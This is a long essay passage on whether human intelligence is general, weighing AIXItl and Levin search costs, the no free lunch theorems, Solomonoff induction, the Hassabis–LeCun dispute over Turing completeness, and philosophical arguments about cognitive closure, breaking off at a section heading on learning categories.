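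Time is an even bigger problem, because there are about 2^l programs to run at each turn, so a turn takes about 2^l × t. Suppose, unrealistically, that a 40-bit program, the length of a five-letter word in ordinary computer text, could do everything a brain does and took one second per decision. AIXItl would then need almost 35,000 years per decision. It would also need time to set up the proofs, which Hutter expects to be even longer because proofs are typically much longer than the programs they are about.

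The post's author replied similarly that AIXItl matches the brain only with a slow-down of 2 to the power of the length of a program that emulates the brain. The commenter agreed that the slow-down was large but disputed this figure, without giving another. He has a point, because a shorter program might solve problems as well as a brain does without emulating one. But nobody knows of such a program, and even one of 500 bits would make AIXItl hopelessly slow, by a factor of 2^500.

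He also suggested that a clever choice of programming language could deal with the large additive constant, provided one knows which language to use. That language would contain the knowledge that makes the right programs short. The brain has the same advantage if its prior suits the world it lives in.

According to the post, a serious comparison would need a measure of intelligence that accounts for limited resources. Achille and Soatto likewise want to measure intelligent behaviour by success per unit of time or computation. If AIXItl had only the one second that the brain takes, the theorem would guarantee that it matches 40-bit programs that run for less than a trillionth of a second, but not that it matches the brain.

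Another participant objected that AIXItl is just brute-force search, and that its optimality is nearly a tautology once "general" means knowing nothing about the problem in advance. The commenter denied this and cited Hutter's original report from 2000, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. But the agent in that report runs all 2^l programs at every turn and picks the best output, so the objector was right about the method. He was wrong to say that the theory treats every candidate as equally likely, because AIXI gives more weight to simpler environments. He was still right that an agent with some built-in knowledge of the physical world could do better there than AIXItl, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

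The brain could be general even if AIXItl outperformed it, because a solver can handle a wide range of problems without being the best at them. If losing to a more capable agent made a solver narrow, AIXItl would probably be narrow too, since *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes a family of agents that cover environments outside AIXItl's limits.

Probably no computable agent would meet a standard of generality set by AIXI, since AIXI ranks above them all. Hutter expected AIXItl to approach AIXI in some sense as its limits grow. However, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no algorithm can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's choices. They could only construct an agent whose guesses settle on actions within a chosen margin of the highest expected reward. If the standard rules out every computable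 agent, it can't distinguish a person from a chess program.

### Specialised solvers with a general fallback

Hutter considers AIXI a simple theory that covers everything, but he concedes that in practice one should supply special-purpose methods "from the very beginning" to save computation. This suggests another way a brain could be fast on some problems and slow on others. It could have specialised solvers, perhaps for faces, speech and throwing, and fall back on a slow general search when none of them works.

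Adding the fallback adds little time because, as Schmidhuber notes, running two methods side by side, with half the time each, is at most about twice as slow as running the better one alone. A brain might divide half its time equally among 50 specialised solvers and spend the other half on a Levin search. Each solver would get a hundredth of the time, so a problem that suits one of them would take at most 100 times as long as that solver would need alone. Every other problem would take about twice its usual t/P. If the brain can recognise which solver suits a problem, it can avoid most of the hundredfold delay.

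This arrangement is also formally a Levin search with a particular prior, in which each specialised solver has a weight of one in a hundred and every program keeps half its original weight. We therefore cannot tell which design the brain has from how long people take on various problems, because a single search with suitable weights would give much the same times.

A single biased solver and specialised solvers respond differently when the problems or the weights change. In a single biased solver, the weight is mostly on parts that many solutions share, such as the instructions that Schmidhuber's system reused, whereas specialised solvers don't share their parts with each other. The table shows the expected results in each case.

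| Observation | One biased general solver | Specialised solvers with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Problems just outside a fast class | The search time doubles with each extra bit in the solution | The time jumps straight to that of the general search |
| A new problem that combines two fast skills | Fairly fast, since two 10-bit parts make a solution of little more than 20 bits | As slow as other unfamiliar problems |
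| Long practice on one class | Other classes with shared parts get faster, and unrelated ones may get slower | Other classes stay as they were |
| Damage to one part of the system | Many classes get slower together | One class suffers and the rest are spared |

Evidence on which pattern people show comes from work on learning, development and brain injury, and no single row of the table would be decisive. Many overlapping specialised solvers could also slow down gradually at the edge of a fast class of problems. If they could pass results to one another, they would be fast on new combinations too. A fallback that stored its solutions as new specialised solvers would improve with practice, although at first only on the class it had practised. With enough of these additions, the second design becomes the first.

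New combinations are probably the most useful test, because the solver cannot have a ready-made answer to a problem nobody has practised. But to predict which combinations should be easy, the experimenter would have to choose a description language beforehand, and nobody knows which language the brain uses.

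## What the no free lunch theorems show about general intelligence

A solver can give more weight to some programs only by giving less to others. The no free lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, describe a similar trade-off for learning from examples. People often cite them to argue that nothing can be generally intelligent.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. Someone gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and has to predict whether it will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule gets all three predictions right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in another three, and none right in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is therefore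 right half the time, even if it ignores the evidence.

Two rules with the same average can still perform differently on individual histories. Suppose Ann always predicts a tasty bowl, while Ben predicts bland bowls until the first tasty one and tasty bowls after that. Ann makes fewer mistakes than Ben in four of the eight histories, Ben makes fewer in two, and they tie in two. But Ann never wins by more than one mistake, while Ben wins by three if every bowl is bland, and each makes 12 mistakes across the eight histories. More generally, according to a research brief from the Santa Fe Institute, one method can be slightly better than another in most circumstances, but only by being far worse in the rest.

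### Counting the possible functions

The version of the theorem that Ebtekar and colleagues use concerns functions that assign one of k outputs to each of n inputs. If a learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs, then:

- exactly k^(n−m) functions fit what it has seen
- for any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give each of the k possible outputs.

The proof is a counting argument. A function that fits the observations can have any of k outputs at each of the n−m unseen inputs, so k^(n−m) functions fit. If we fix the output at one unseen input, k^(n−m−1) of them remain, whichever output we choose. So any prediction of the output at that input is right for exactly one in k of the functions that fit.

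In the arithmetic that wraps round at 19, n and k are both 19 and m is 3. So 19¹⁵ of the functions that fit the data (about 15 quintillion) agree with f(x) = x at 0, and just as many agree with the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 there.

Counting the functions in a family doesn't justify preferring f(x) = x to the cubic. A statistician might argue that f(x) = x belongs to a smaller family, since this arithmetic has only 361 straight lines but 130,321 polynomials up to the third degree, and a member of a small family is less likely to fit three points by luck. However, the cubic also belongs to a family of 361, the functions that begin with x³ − 4x² and end with any straight line. That family seems like cheating because its first two terms come from a rule built to fit the data. But Ebtekar and colleagues ask what makes the straight lines seem any less tailored, and counting can't explain this because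 the two families are the same size.

The theorem covers only a learner's performance on cases it did not see in training. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) defends this choice, arguing that a learner's ability to reproduce its training examples is usually not of interest and could make the results misleading. If training examples counted, a learner with a perfect memory could score well without being able to generalise.

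### The argument against generality

With its steps written out, the argument from the theorem to human narrowness goes like this:

1. Averaged over all possible problems, every learner does exactly as well as guessing.
2. So a learner that beats guessing on some problems does worse than guessing on others.
3. A general learner would beat guessing on average over all possible problems.
4. The theorem covers people, because they also learn from examples.
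5. Therefore no learner is general, and that includes people.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem in this way against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that nobody can call a system general without specifying which tasks count and how often each comes up. He adds that people do not meet any formal standard of generality, because their abilities reflect a narrow range of natural and cultural tasks. His first point seems right to me, but the second does not follow from it, since the range of tasks people can handle could be limited and still very wide.

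Step 2 is true but sounds more damaging than it is. There are about 2 × 10²⁴ functions from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. If a learner gets 1,000 patterned functions completely right after three observations, its average accuracy on all the others has to fall below one in nineteen by only about 5 × 10⁻²². The losses can be concentrated, though. For any learner that answers yes or no, Putnam's trick of reversing each prediction produces a problem on which the learner gets every unseen case wrong.

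The conclusion depends on step 3, which counts every logically possible problem equally.

### A world without regularities

Counting all functions equally amounts to assuming that a separate roll of a fair die determines each output, so earlier outputs carry no information about later ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that on this assumption, a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the equal weighting as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. Step 3 therefore requires a general learner to succeed even when it can learn nothing from the data.

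Almost all the problems that the no free lunch theorems average over are patternless. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, cite a bound showing that fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. To test whether real data are also patternless, they trained neural networks to predict the labels in image and tabular data sets, then added up the bits needed to describe each network and correct its errors. For most of the data sets, the total was well below the length of the plain list of labels, which would be almost impossible if the labels were random.

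They also rearranged tables of data, such as airline delays, into images and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks still learned to predict the labels, although the tables had no spatial structure. A bias that suits one class of problems can therefore help with apparently unrelated ones.

If we instead weight problems by simplicity, some learners beat guessing on average. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for functions that assign 0 or 1 to each input, using Solomonoff's weights and a learner that sees all but a fixed number of the inputs. The function that always gives 1 has a short program however many inputs there are, so its weight stays above some fixed amount. A function that gives 1 on every training input and 0 somewhere else needs a program that includes where it changes, and its weight shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. With enough inputs,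 a learner that has seen only 1s therefore does better than chance by predicting 1. On all other data, it can do at least as well as chance by picking the better of two constant guesses.

Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", since the advantage may be tiny. Their second result, which is more useful, limits the error rate of a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its examples. The rate is at most roughly twice the function's description length divided by the number of examples. A rule of 1,000 bits would give at most about 2% errors after 100,000 examples, provided that these were a small random sample of all the cases. This bound measures speed by the number of examples needed, and no computer can carry out the method exactly.

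Even a good bias can fail on badly chosen examples. Lattimore and Hutter take the sixteen strings of four binary digits and label each with its first digit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule that fits them is probably "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight.

### Why past success cannot justify the bias

Lattimore and Hutter concede that a preference for simplicity is still a bias, though they call it universal because it favours no particular type of pattern. What counts as simple also depends on the reference machine. Some uneven weightings don't help, because they have enough symmetry that all learners still do equally well. Wolpert (2021) goes further in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, arguing that, loosely speaking, for any two methods, as many priors favour the first as favour the second.

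One response to the theorems is to justify a method only relative to its assumptions. Cross-validation is the common practice of trying several methods on held-back examples and choosing the one that does best. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Wolpert holds that this has no more formal justification than choosing the one that does worst. They reply that cross-validation takes a list of candidates, and that learning theory shows it does well relative to whatever list it gets. But *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) acknowledges that no choice of assumptions has an absolute justification.

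Experience can't justify the assumptions, as Ebtekar and colleagues show with a version of the theorem for learning to learn. That includes scientists' centuries of success with simple rules and the billions of years evolution has had to weed out bad biases. Suppose a learner meets N problems in turn, each a function from n inputs to k outputs, and finds out the whole function each time. There are k^n possible functions, so we can number them. Predicting the next problem then means learning a single larger function, which maps each position in the series to the number of the problem at that position.

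The original counting argument applies to this larger function. After m problems, each of the k^n functions is the next problem in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of the possible continuations. So even if the first million problems were all simple, the argument gives no reason to expect the next one to be simple.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population has one function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, and every such function is equally common. Each day brings one input x, and only the creatures whose output is also x survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, one creature in 6,859 is left. These survivors have a perfect record, but only one in nineteen of them survives a new input on the fourth day, the same fraction as on the first. Natural selection improves the survivors' prospects only if some functions are more common than others in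 the starting population. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real life began with such a bias, because molecules form simple computing devices more easily than complicated ones.

The theorem rules out justifying a bias by its past success, but evolution could still have given people a bias that works. For the question of whether people are general, it would be enough that the bias works, even if nobody can prove without assumptions that it had to.

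### Simplicity relative to background information

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz defends meta-induction, the strategy of following whichever available methods have predicted best so far. Wolpert replies that its advantage comes from correlations between the errors of different methods, which the theorems allow. He also accuses Schurz of relying on a prior that physics contradicts. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), Schurz denies that meta-induction depends on any particular prior.

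Ebtekar and colleagues follow Schurz in comparing a learner only with methods that are accessible to it. A forecaster who does worse than someone with next year's sports results has no reason to regret her method, because she could not have got those results. They therefore replace absolute simplicity with simplicity relative to the learner's background information.

Formally, they give the reference machine a second input tape whose contents, q, are everything the learner already has. Programs can look things up on this tape, so a program that uses a stored fact needs only a short reference to it. The rest of the method is Solomonoff's. More background does not always help. A library that holds every possible 410-page book is useless, because directions to a particular book would be about as long as its text.

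Their main theorem compares this predictor with any rival p on any data x:

loss of the predictor with q − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x | q) + c

The losses are log losses in bits, p is the rival's program and everything stored in it, and c depends only on the reference machine. I(p : x | q) is the information that p adds about the data x, which is the number of bits by which the predictor's loss on x would fall if the predictor had p as well as q.

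The proof uses an imaginary predictor with access to both p and q. This predictor can run the rival's program, so it does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant. By definition, the predictor with only q is I(p : x | q) bits behind the imaginary one, so it is behind the rival by at most that amount plus a constant.

Suppose the data are the results of 1,000 evenly matched games. The predictor with ordinary background loses about 1,000 bits, while a rival that has the results stored in it loses none. The theorem allows this gap because the rival has 1,000 bits of extra information about the results. If the rival instead stores a million unrelated random digits, its extra information is close to zero and it gains almost nothing. The older bound, which depends on the length of the rival's program, would have allowed a gap of millions of bits in that case.

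A second theorem shows that clever design cannot create the missing information. If a program of r bits writes predictors, it can on average give them at most about r bits of information about the data beyond what q supplies, even if it uses coin tosses. Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to engineers by assuming that every physical process is computable. Scientists and evolution would then be able to gather information from the world but not create it.

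The proposal answers the theorem for learning to learn by guaranteeing only that no accessible method would do much better. Its predictions may still be inaccurate, since the world may have no regularities to find. The proposal seems to me the best available defence of a preference for simplicity, although it still requires a reference machine and applies only to forecasts that give probabilities. If the predictor has to say whether the next bit is 0 or 1, a sequence like Putnam's can make it wrong every time, while one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time.

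### A brain with genes and a culture

Ebtekar and colleagues extend the idea to living things. On their account, natural selection gives each generation a richer starting point, and education, experience and culture add to it. For example, someone who knows the calendar can describe the sequence 31, 28, 31, 30 very briefly and will predict 31 next. Someone who has never seen a calendar would need more than twelve numbers before the pattern began to repeat. Inherited knowledge could work similarly for faces, where people need few examples because their visual system already contains much of the description.

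Using this as a theory of human speed goes beyond the paper in at least three ways. First, it assumes that the brain makes nearly full use of what it has. The ideal predictor can draw on everything in q, and false beliefs there do it little harm because some of its programs ignore them. But people forget things they have learned and find it hard to set a superstition aside. The paper's evidence for approximations to the ideal comes from neural networks, not people.

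Another gap is that this predictor, like Solomonoff's, has unlimited computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues say that with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A short description relative to q should reduce the number of examples needed, but it reduces thinking time only if the brain also uses a search method similar to Levin's.

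It is also unclear which information counts as background and which as data. If a predictor treats a long run of 0s as data, its forecast for another 0 approaches certainty. If it starts afresh with the same run stored as background in q, it always keeps some fixed minimum probability for a 1, however long the run was. Starting afresh limits the loss in every new episode, while treating everything as data gives a better limit on the total loss. A theory of the brain would have to specify whether a person's memories are background or data.

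### Uneven speed without narrowness

The need for a bias does explain why every learner is fast on some problems and slow on others, at least when we measure speed by the number of examples needed. Observing a function on 19 values at three inputs can give 6,859 different results, and a learner without randomness guesses one function for each result. So after seeing those three inputs, it can get at most 6,859 of the two septillion functions completely right, and it needs more examples to learn any of the others. A learner with a different bias can get different functions right, but still at most 6,859 of them.

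But this limit also applies to Solomonoff induction, which eventually learns to predict any computable sequence. Solomonoff induction, a person and a random guesser all get the same average score when all functions are weighted equally, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish a wide learner from a narrow one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* similarly uses Solomonoff induction as evidence that general learning is possible if the environment has some structure, of whatever type.

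Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, but most of the others have hardly any pattern. A full table for a function on 19 values takes about 81 bits, and fewer than one such function in 850,000 can be described in 60 bits or less. A learner has to see every entry of a patternless table to learn it, and a person with a notebook can do that as well as any other learner. Showing that people are narrow would require finding patterned problems that other learners can master but people cannot, however many examples they see.

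## Whether people are general in the sense that a Turing machine is

Demis Hassabis accepts that any finite mind must specialise to some degree, but he calls the brain general because of what it could learn with enough time and memory. He argued this in December 2025 in reply to Yann LeCun, who had said for years that human intelligence is not general. In a Paris talk in February 2025, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called human intelligence "quite specialized" and the term AGI "kind of a misnomer".

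According to The Decoder, LeCun said in *EP20* (2025), a 15 December episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, that general intelligence does not exist and that people's belief in their own generality is "simply an illusion". Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general with universal intelligence. He wrote that the architecture of a general system is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and he described human brains and today's large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines".

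According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*, LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words. He conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning it could compute whatever a universal Turing machine can. But he objected that the brain is highly inefficient at most computational problems and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all functions.

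Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, conceded less in 2026, calling approximate Turing completeness "far from an obvious fact". They also deny confusing "general" with "universal". They think people can neither act intelligently in every computable environment, which is what they mean by "universal", nor adapt to any computable task given time and resources, which is what they think Hassabis means by "general".

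### Chess as evidence for both sides

LeCun's main example is chess. He says people "suck" at it because they lack the speed and memory to search through the possible moves and replies. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player in history, is good only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

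But "much better than Carlsen" is also a comparison between players. The only standard that avoids such comparisons is perfect play, and nobody knows what perfect play in chess looks like. The example does show that Carlsen plays far worse than a cheap computer given the same time to think. With unlimited time, he could work through the program's rules on paper and play its moves. If the program examined ten million positions per move and he spent a minute on each, without sleep, one move would take him 19 years. LeCun's explanation is therefore compatible with Hassabis's claim, which requires only enough time and memory.

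Hassabis finds it more remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that "were evolved for hunter gathering". Chess is weak evidence of generality, because people who invent a game choose rules that people can play. Aircraft are better evidence, because people did not choose how air and metal behave. But building aircraft took many people, with instruments and written records, so they are better evidence of what people can learn together than of what a single brain can learn. This evidence rests on what people have learned, so it would be just as strong if nobody had ever thought of a Turing machine.

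### The argument from Turing completeness

The theoretical claim needs an argument of its own:

1. Every computable problem has a program that solves it on a Turing machine.
2. A person can follow any such program by rule.
3. Paper supplies as much memory as the program needs.
4. So a person with enough paper and time can compute anything computable.
5. Anyone who can compute anything computable has general intelligence.
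6. Therefore, people have general intelligence.

*On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) supports step 2. Turing designed his machine by simplifying what a person does when calculating. The tape is a one-dimensional version of the squared paper on which children do sums, as Infostory's *Alan Turing On Computable Numbers* (2013) explains, and the machine's internal states correspond to the person's states of mind. The person changes only the squares he is looking at. He can move his attention only to squares he can recognise immediately, so each new square has to be within a fixed distance of one he has just observed.

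According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Turing wanted to show that a machine can do anything a person can do by a definite method. The argument for human generality depends on the converse, that a person can do anything the machine can. This is easier to accept, because Turing made the machine's steps simple enough for a person to carry out.

#### Memory

Step 3 is essential because a brain on its own has limited working memory. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who lists multiplying ten-digit numbers among the tasks to which the human intellect is not adapted. With paper, most adults could do such a multiplication in about fifteen minutes, using a hundred one-digit multiplications and some addition.

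It seems fair to credit a person with what she can do only with a notebook, because a computer also needs its memory chips to do much. Paper is finite, so a person with a notebook only approximates a Turing machine, as every real computer does.

#### Errors

A mechanical method, as Calculemus' *CT thesis* defines it, always produces the desired result "if carried out without error". People make errors, so they are less likely to complete a long computation correctly than a short one. If a clerk gets one step in a thousand wrong on average, the chance that he completes 1,000 steps correctly is about 37%, and for 10,000 steps it is about one in 22,000.

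Checking solves most of this problem. If three such clerks do every step separately and go with the majority, the majority is wrong on about three steps in a million, and they have a 97% chance of completing 10,000 steps correctly. Five clerks have about a 99% chance of completing a million steps correctly. These figures assume that the clerks make their mistakes independently. If they do, errors make long computations slower but don't rule them out. Checking would not help if all the clerks had misunderstood the same rule.

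#### Lifespan

Yampolskiy proposes a test of what people cannot learn. The tester estimates how fast an average person works on a task, then shows that even a life of 120 years would be too short to finish learning it, although a computer could do so in seconds. Some computations are certainly too long for a person to finish in that time. A person who carried out one step per second for 120 years without a break would complete about 3.8 billion steps, which a fast processor can do in about a second. With the four-rule program that adds one to a number written as a row of 1s, that is just enough steps to add one to 1.9 billion.

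However, one person does not have to finish the job. Turing considered a human computer who stops work and leaves a "note of instructions" explaining how to continue. The note and the symbols on the tape completely determine the state of the computation, so someone else can take over. Lifespan therefore limits what one person can compute much more than what people can compute together. Yampolskiy allows that an AI system with all the abilities of existing systems might outperform any individual but not humanity as a whole.

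#### Running a program and finding it

Hassabis wrote that brains could *learn* anything computable, but step 4 is only the claim that a person could *compute* it. To compute something, she needs the right program, and she can know that one exists without knowing which it is.

Turing gave an example in a correction to his 1936 paper. Mathematicians can calculate upper and lower limits for Euler's constant, roughly 0.577, that are as close together as they like. A machine can usually print a number's binary digits by waiting until both limits agree on the next one. But if Euler's constant were a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, the limits might never agree, and the machine would wait forever. The digits could then be printed by a different machine, which prints a finite list of digits followed by 0s. So some machine prints the digits, but Turing pointed out that nobody could yet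 describe it, because nobody knew whether the constant was such a fraction. A clerk could have followed either program without knowing which one was right.

If time doesn't matter, the weak claim about reach (people can execute any program) implies the strong one (people can find any program) for problems whose answers a person can check. Levin's search is itself a program, so a clerk can follow it by rule. He will eventually find a program that solves such a problem, even if he never has an idea of his own.

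But this search is absurdly slow. If the clerk takes one second to run and check each candidate, a 31-bit solution will take him about 68 years and a 32-bit one about 136. Within one lifetime, he can therefore expect to find only programs shorter than 32 bits, the length of a four-letter word in ordinary computer text.

#### What step 5 would include

Even if we accept all of step 4, step 5 implies that far too many things are intelligent. The new laptop with only a programming language installed would qualify, although it learns nothing. So would an ape's brain, if Deutsch is right about its hardware, although nobody expects apes to invent calculus.

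Turing completeness is therefore close to a minimum requirement for generality. It means that people can solve any computable problem, given enough time and paper. But it gives no reason to expect people to learn widely in practice, which is what Hassabis's examples of science and aircraft are about. LeCun's complaint about inefficiency is fair, but it concerns speed, and the claim that the brain is a general intelligence already allows for it to be very slow on some problems.

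### Counting the functions a brain can compute

LeCun's other objection is that a brain can represent only a tiny fraction of all functions. A device that reads n on/off switches and outputs yes or no computes a Boolean function. The switches have 2^n possible settings, and a function assigns an output to each one, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. Two switches give 4 settings and 16 functions, while five give 32 settings and about 4.3 billion functions. Sixty switches give about 1.15 × 10^18 settings.

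Now suppose that 10^15 bits are enough to describe everything about a person's brain that affects her answers. There are at most 2^(10^15) possible brains of this kind, and each computes one function of the 60 switches. The share of the functions that any such brain could compute is therefore at most

2^(10^15) / 2^(2^60) ≈ 2^(−1.15 × 10^18)

As a decimal, this number has about 347 quadrillion zeros after the point before any other digit.

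The calculation is correct, but a similar one applies to every finite machine. A table of a function's answers needs one bit for each setting of the switches, so each extra switch doubles its length. A device with 10^15 bits can store an arbitrary table for 49 switches, but not for 50. A one-terabyte disk reaches its limit at 42. Even a computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could not store an arbitrary table for 266 switches, which is fewer than the 289 pixels in a 17-by-17 black-and-white picture.

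By this measure, a brain is slightly more general than a terabyte disk and exactly as general as anything else that stores 10^15 bits, including a fixed table of answers that never learns anything. Because the measure depends on storage, it can't show that people are more specialised than a better-designed mind with the same storage.

The argument does refute the claim that a brain of fixed size could compute every function of 60 inputs. But Hassabis's claim allows for more memory, which can include a table on paper. Nearly all the functions that the brain can't compute are also patternless, so no learner could store them in much less space than the full table. Other functions have short programs. There are fewer than 2^1001 programs of up to 1,000 bits, and a brain with 10^15 bits has room for any one of them, or for a trillion at a time. We can't tell by counting whether people would find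 these programs or how long they would take to run them.

LeCun had used a version of the argument in a 2019 interview, transcribed in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. He treated the million nerve fibres that leave one eye as a million switches and said that they allow 2^1,000,000 functions. That is the number of patterns the fibres can carry, and the number of functions is 2^(2^1,000,000). His argument fails with the smaller figure, because a million bits are enough to specify any one of 2^1,000,000 functions and a brain has far more than a million bits.

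In the same interview, LeCun gave a argument that is probably better, because it involves a problem with a pattern. He imagined a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the million fibres into a fixed random order. He says the child's visual cortex would never learn to see as well as a normal one. Its connections are mostly local, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would now arrive far apart.

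The shuffled signals still contain all the information. Neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, so a learner could work out which fibres come from neighbouring points by checking which signals tend to match. A million fibres make about 500 billion pairs. A computer that compares a billion pairs per second would finish in about eight minutes, but a person with a notebook who compares one pair per second would need about 16,000 years.

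The operation is imaginary, so LeCun's prediction is an informed guess. He may be right about how well the child would see, but Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for photographs could still learn from tables with no spatial structure, which suggests that a locally wired learner might do badly without failing completely. If LeCun is right, human vision depends on wiring that suits the physical world, and people have only a hopelessly slow substitute when the wiring doesn't fit. That would be a strong case that people are much faster at some problems than others, but it would be a case against their being able to solve a wide range of problems only if slow methods don't count.

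### Problems that nobody can conceive

According to LeCun, people have the illusion of being general because they cannot imagine tasks beyond their comprehension. He illustrated this in 2019 with a container of gas. People describe the gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, which take very few bits, and call everything they don't know about its molecules entropy. But the molecules might be moving in a highly structured way that human brains are "not wired to perceive".

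Intelligence tests would not reveal such a blind spot. Yampolskiy quotes Chollet's point that they contain only tasks people can perform, since including others would be pointless. Yampolskiy also quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who noted that dogs can smell odours that people cannot, and asked why anyone should be surprised if there are also "thoughts we cannot think".

This argument weakens one reason for believing in human generality, which is that nobody has ever come across an inconceivable problem. But people would fail to come across one whether or not any existed, so this isn't evidence of blind spots either. LeCun's own examples are problems that people can conceive. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reported that, at the India AI Impact Summit, he listed route planning, chess and solving equations as things people are terrible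 at. People know they are bad at these, and they wrote the programs that do them better. They also know they cannot see ultraviolet light, and they have a good theory of it and instruments that detect it.

Every program is a finite string of symbols, and anyone can start listing these strings in order. A person could therefore, in principle, write down any computable problem, although they might have no idea what it was about. If people have a blind spot for computable problems, it must be in what they can understand.

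The philosopher Colin McGinn has the best-known theory of such limits. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. In 1989, he argued that people are cognitively closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. On his account, people are aware of consciousness only through introspection and of the brain only through perception.

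One could reply that science has many concepts that nobody got from perception or introspection, such as the electromagnetic field, which physicists inferred from its effects. McGinn answers that concepts inferred from observations of the brain would explain only more physical facts. That may be true of the concepts people have so far, but it is hard to see how anyone could know it of every concept they might form later. The comparison with animals is also less convincing because people, unlike a monkey faced with quantum mechanics, at least understand the question, though that doesn't guarantee that they could understand the answer.

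Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, gave a more general argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Any mind must have some built-in structure, and he thought it hard to see how that structure could fail to limit which beliefs the mind can have. People might therefore be unable even to consider the true theory of some subject.

Fodor's argument is plausible for a brain of fixed size, but structure alone does not imply that any computable hypothesis is out of reach. A universal machine has a definite structure, which makes some hypotheses much less likely to come up than others, but Solomonoff induction on that machine still gives every program some weight. People's difficulty with four-dimensional space, which Chollet also mentions, seems to be of this kind. Hardly anyone can picture a four-dimensional cube, but a student can add a fourth coordinate and calculate that it has sixteen corners.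 To show that people are closed to some theory, Fodor would need evidence that they give it no weight at all, even with notation and instruments.

Deutsch takes the opposite view, that people are universal explainers who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. If the brain can run any program, as he argues, it could run the program of an alien mind that understood something people don't.

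However, a person can run a program without understanding what it does. A clerk who carried out the alien's program by hand might not understand the explanation it produced. Deutsch could reply that people can break a long explanation into parts and understand each one. That is often true, but his argument about hardware does not show that it always is. He thinks that apes have suitable hardware too, so people's universality has to come from their program. Nobody has written that program down, so there is no way to check what it leaves out.

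A more ordinary kind of blind spot could be a pattern that machines learn from examples and people don't. Yampolskiy lists several candidates, including guessing a person's face from a recording of their voice, recovering passwords from the sound of typing, and telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. A person could imitate the retina program by following its arithmetic on paper, and would get the answer without seeing any difference between a smoker's eye and anyone else's. If the program needs a billion multiplications per photograph and each takes the person ten seconds, this would take about 317 years. Yampolskiy considers it unlikely that people could learn to make such judgements without a computer, but he cites no experiment in which anyone tried to teach them with thousands of labelled photographs and immediate feedback.

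## Whether human induction approximates the ideal

The claim about method is that people learn by something close to Solomonoff induction. No computable method can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so the claim depends on what "close to" means.

### Three readings of "approximates"

The weakest reading of the claim that human induction approximates the ideal is that people's guesses are close to the ideal's, however people arrive at them. In computer science, an approximation algorithm typically guarantees an output whose value is within some bound of the best possible value (Kwisthout, 2015). To show that people meet such a guarantee, an experimenter needs a set of problems, the ideal's answers to them, and a bound chosen beforehand. In practice, she has to use a version of the ideal that considers a limited set of hypotheses. She also has to say in what respect the answers should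 be close. A doctor who picks a diagnosis with a probability of 29% when the best one has 30% is close to the ideal in probability, but he may be treating a different disease from the one the ideal would pick.

A stronger reading is that the brain runs the same calculation with fewer resources. It might weigh hypotheses by how simple they are and how well they fit, but consider only a few of them. Good guesses alone do not show this, because a learner who goes by the most similar past case may also guess well. Showing it requires evidence about the process, such as whether people with less time make the same mistakes as a search that stops early. Xue and Rahnev (2026) distinguish behaviour from process for Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. They write that Bayesian models could still be correct as abstract descriptions of behaviour even if experiments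 repeatedly failed to find the rule in the brain's algorithms.

The remaining interpretation is that people use the best method the brain's limits allow. Their guesses could then still be far from ideal. To show this, researchers would have to measure those limits and compare people's method with others the brain could have used.

Many cognitive scientists say that the mind approximates Bayesian inference but don't specify what they mean by "approximates". In *Approximating Bayes*, Levy (2025) considers three interpretations of what it means to approximate one computation by executing another, and finds problems with each.

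### Learning categories

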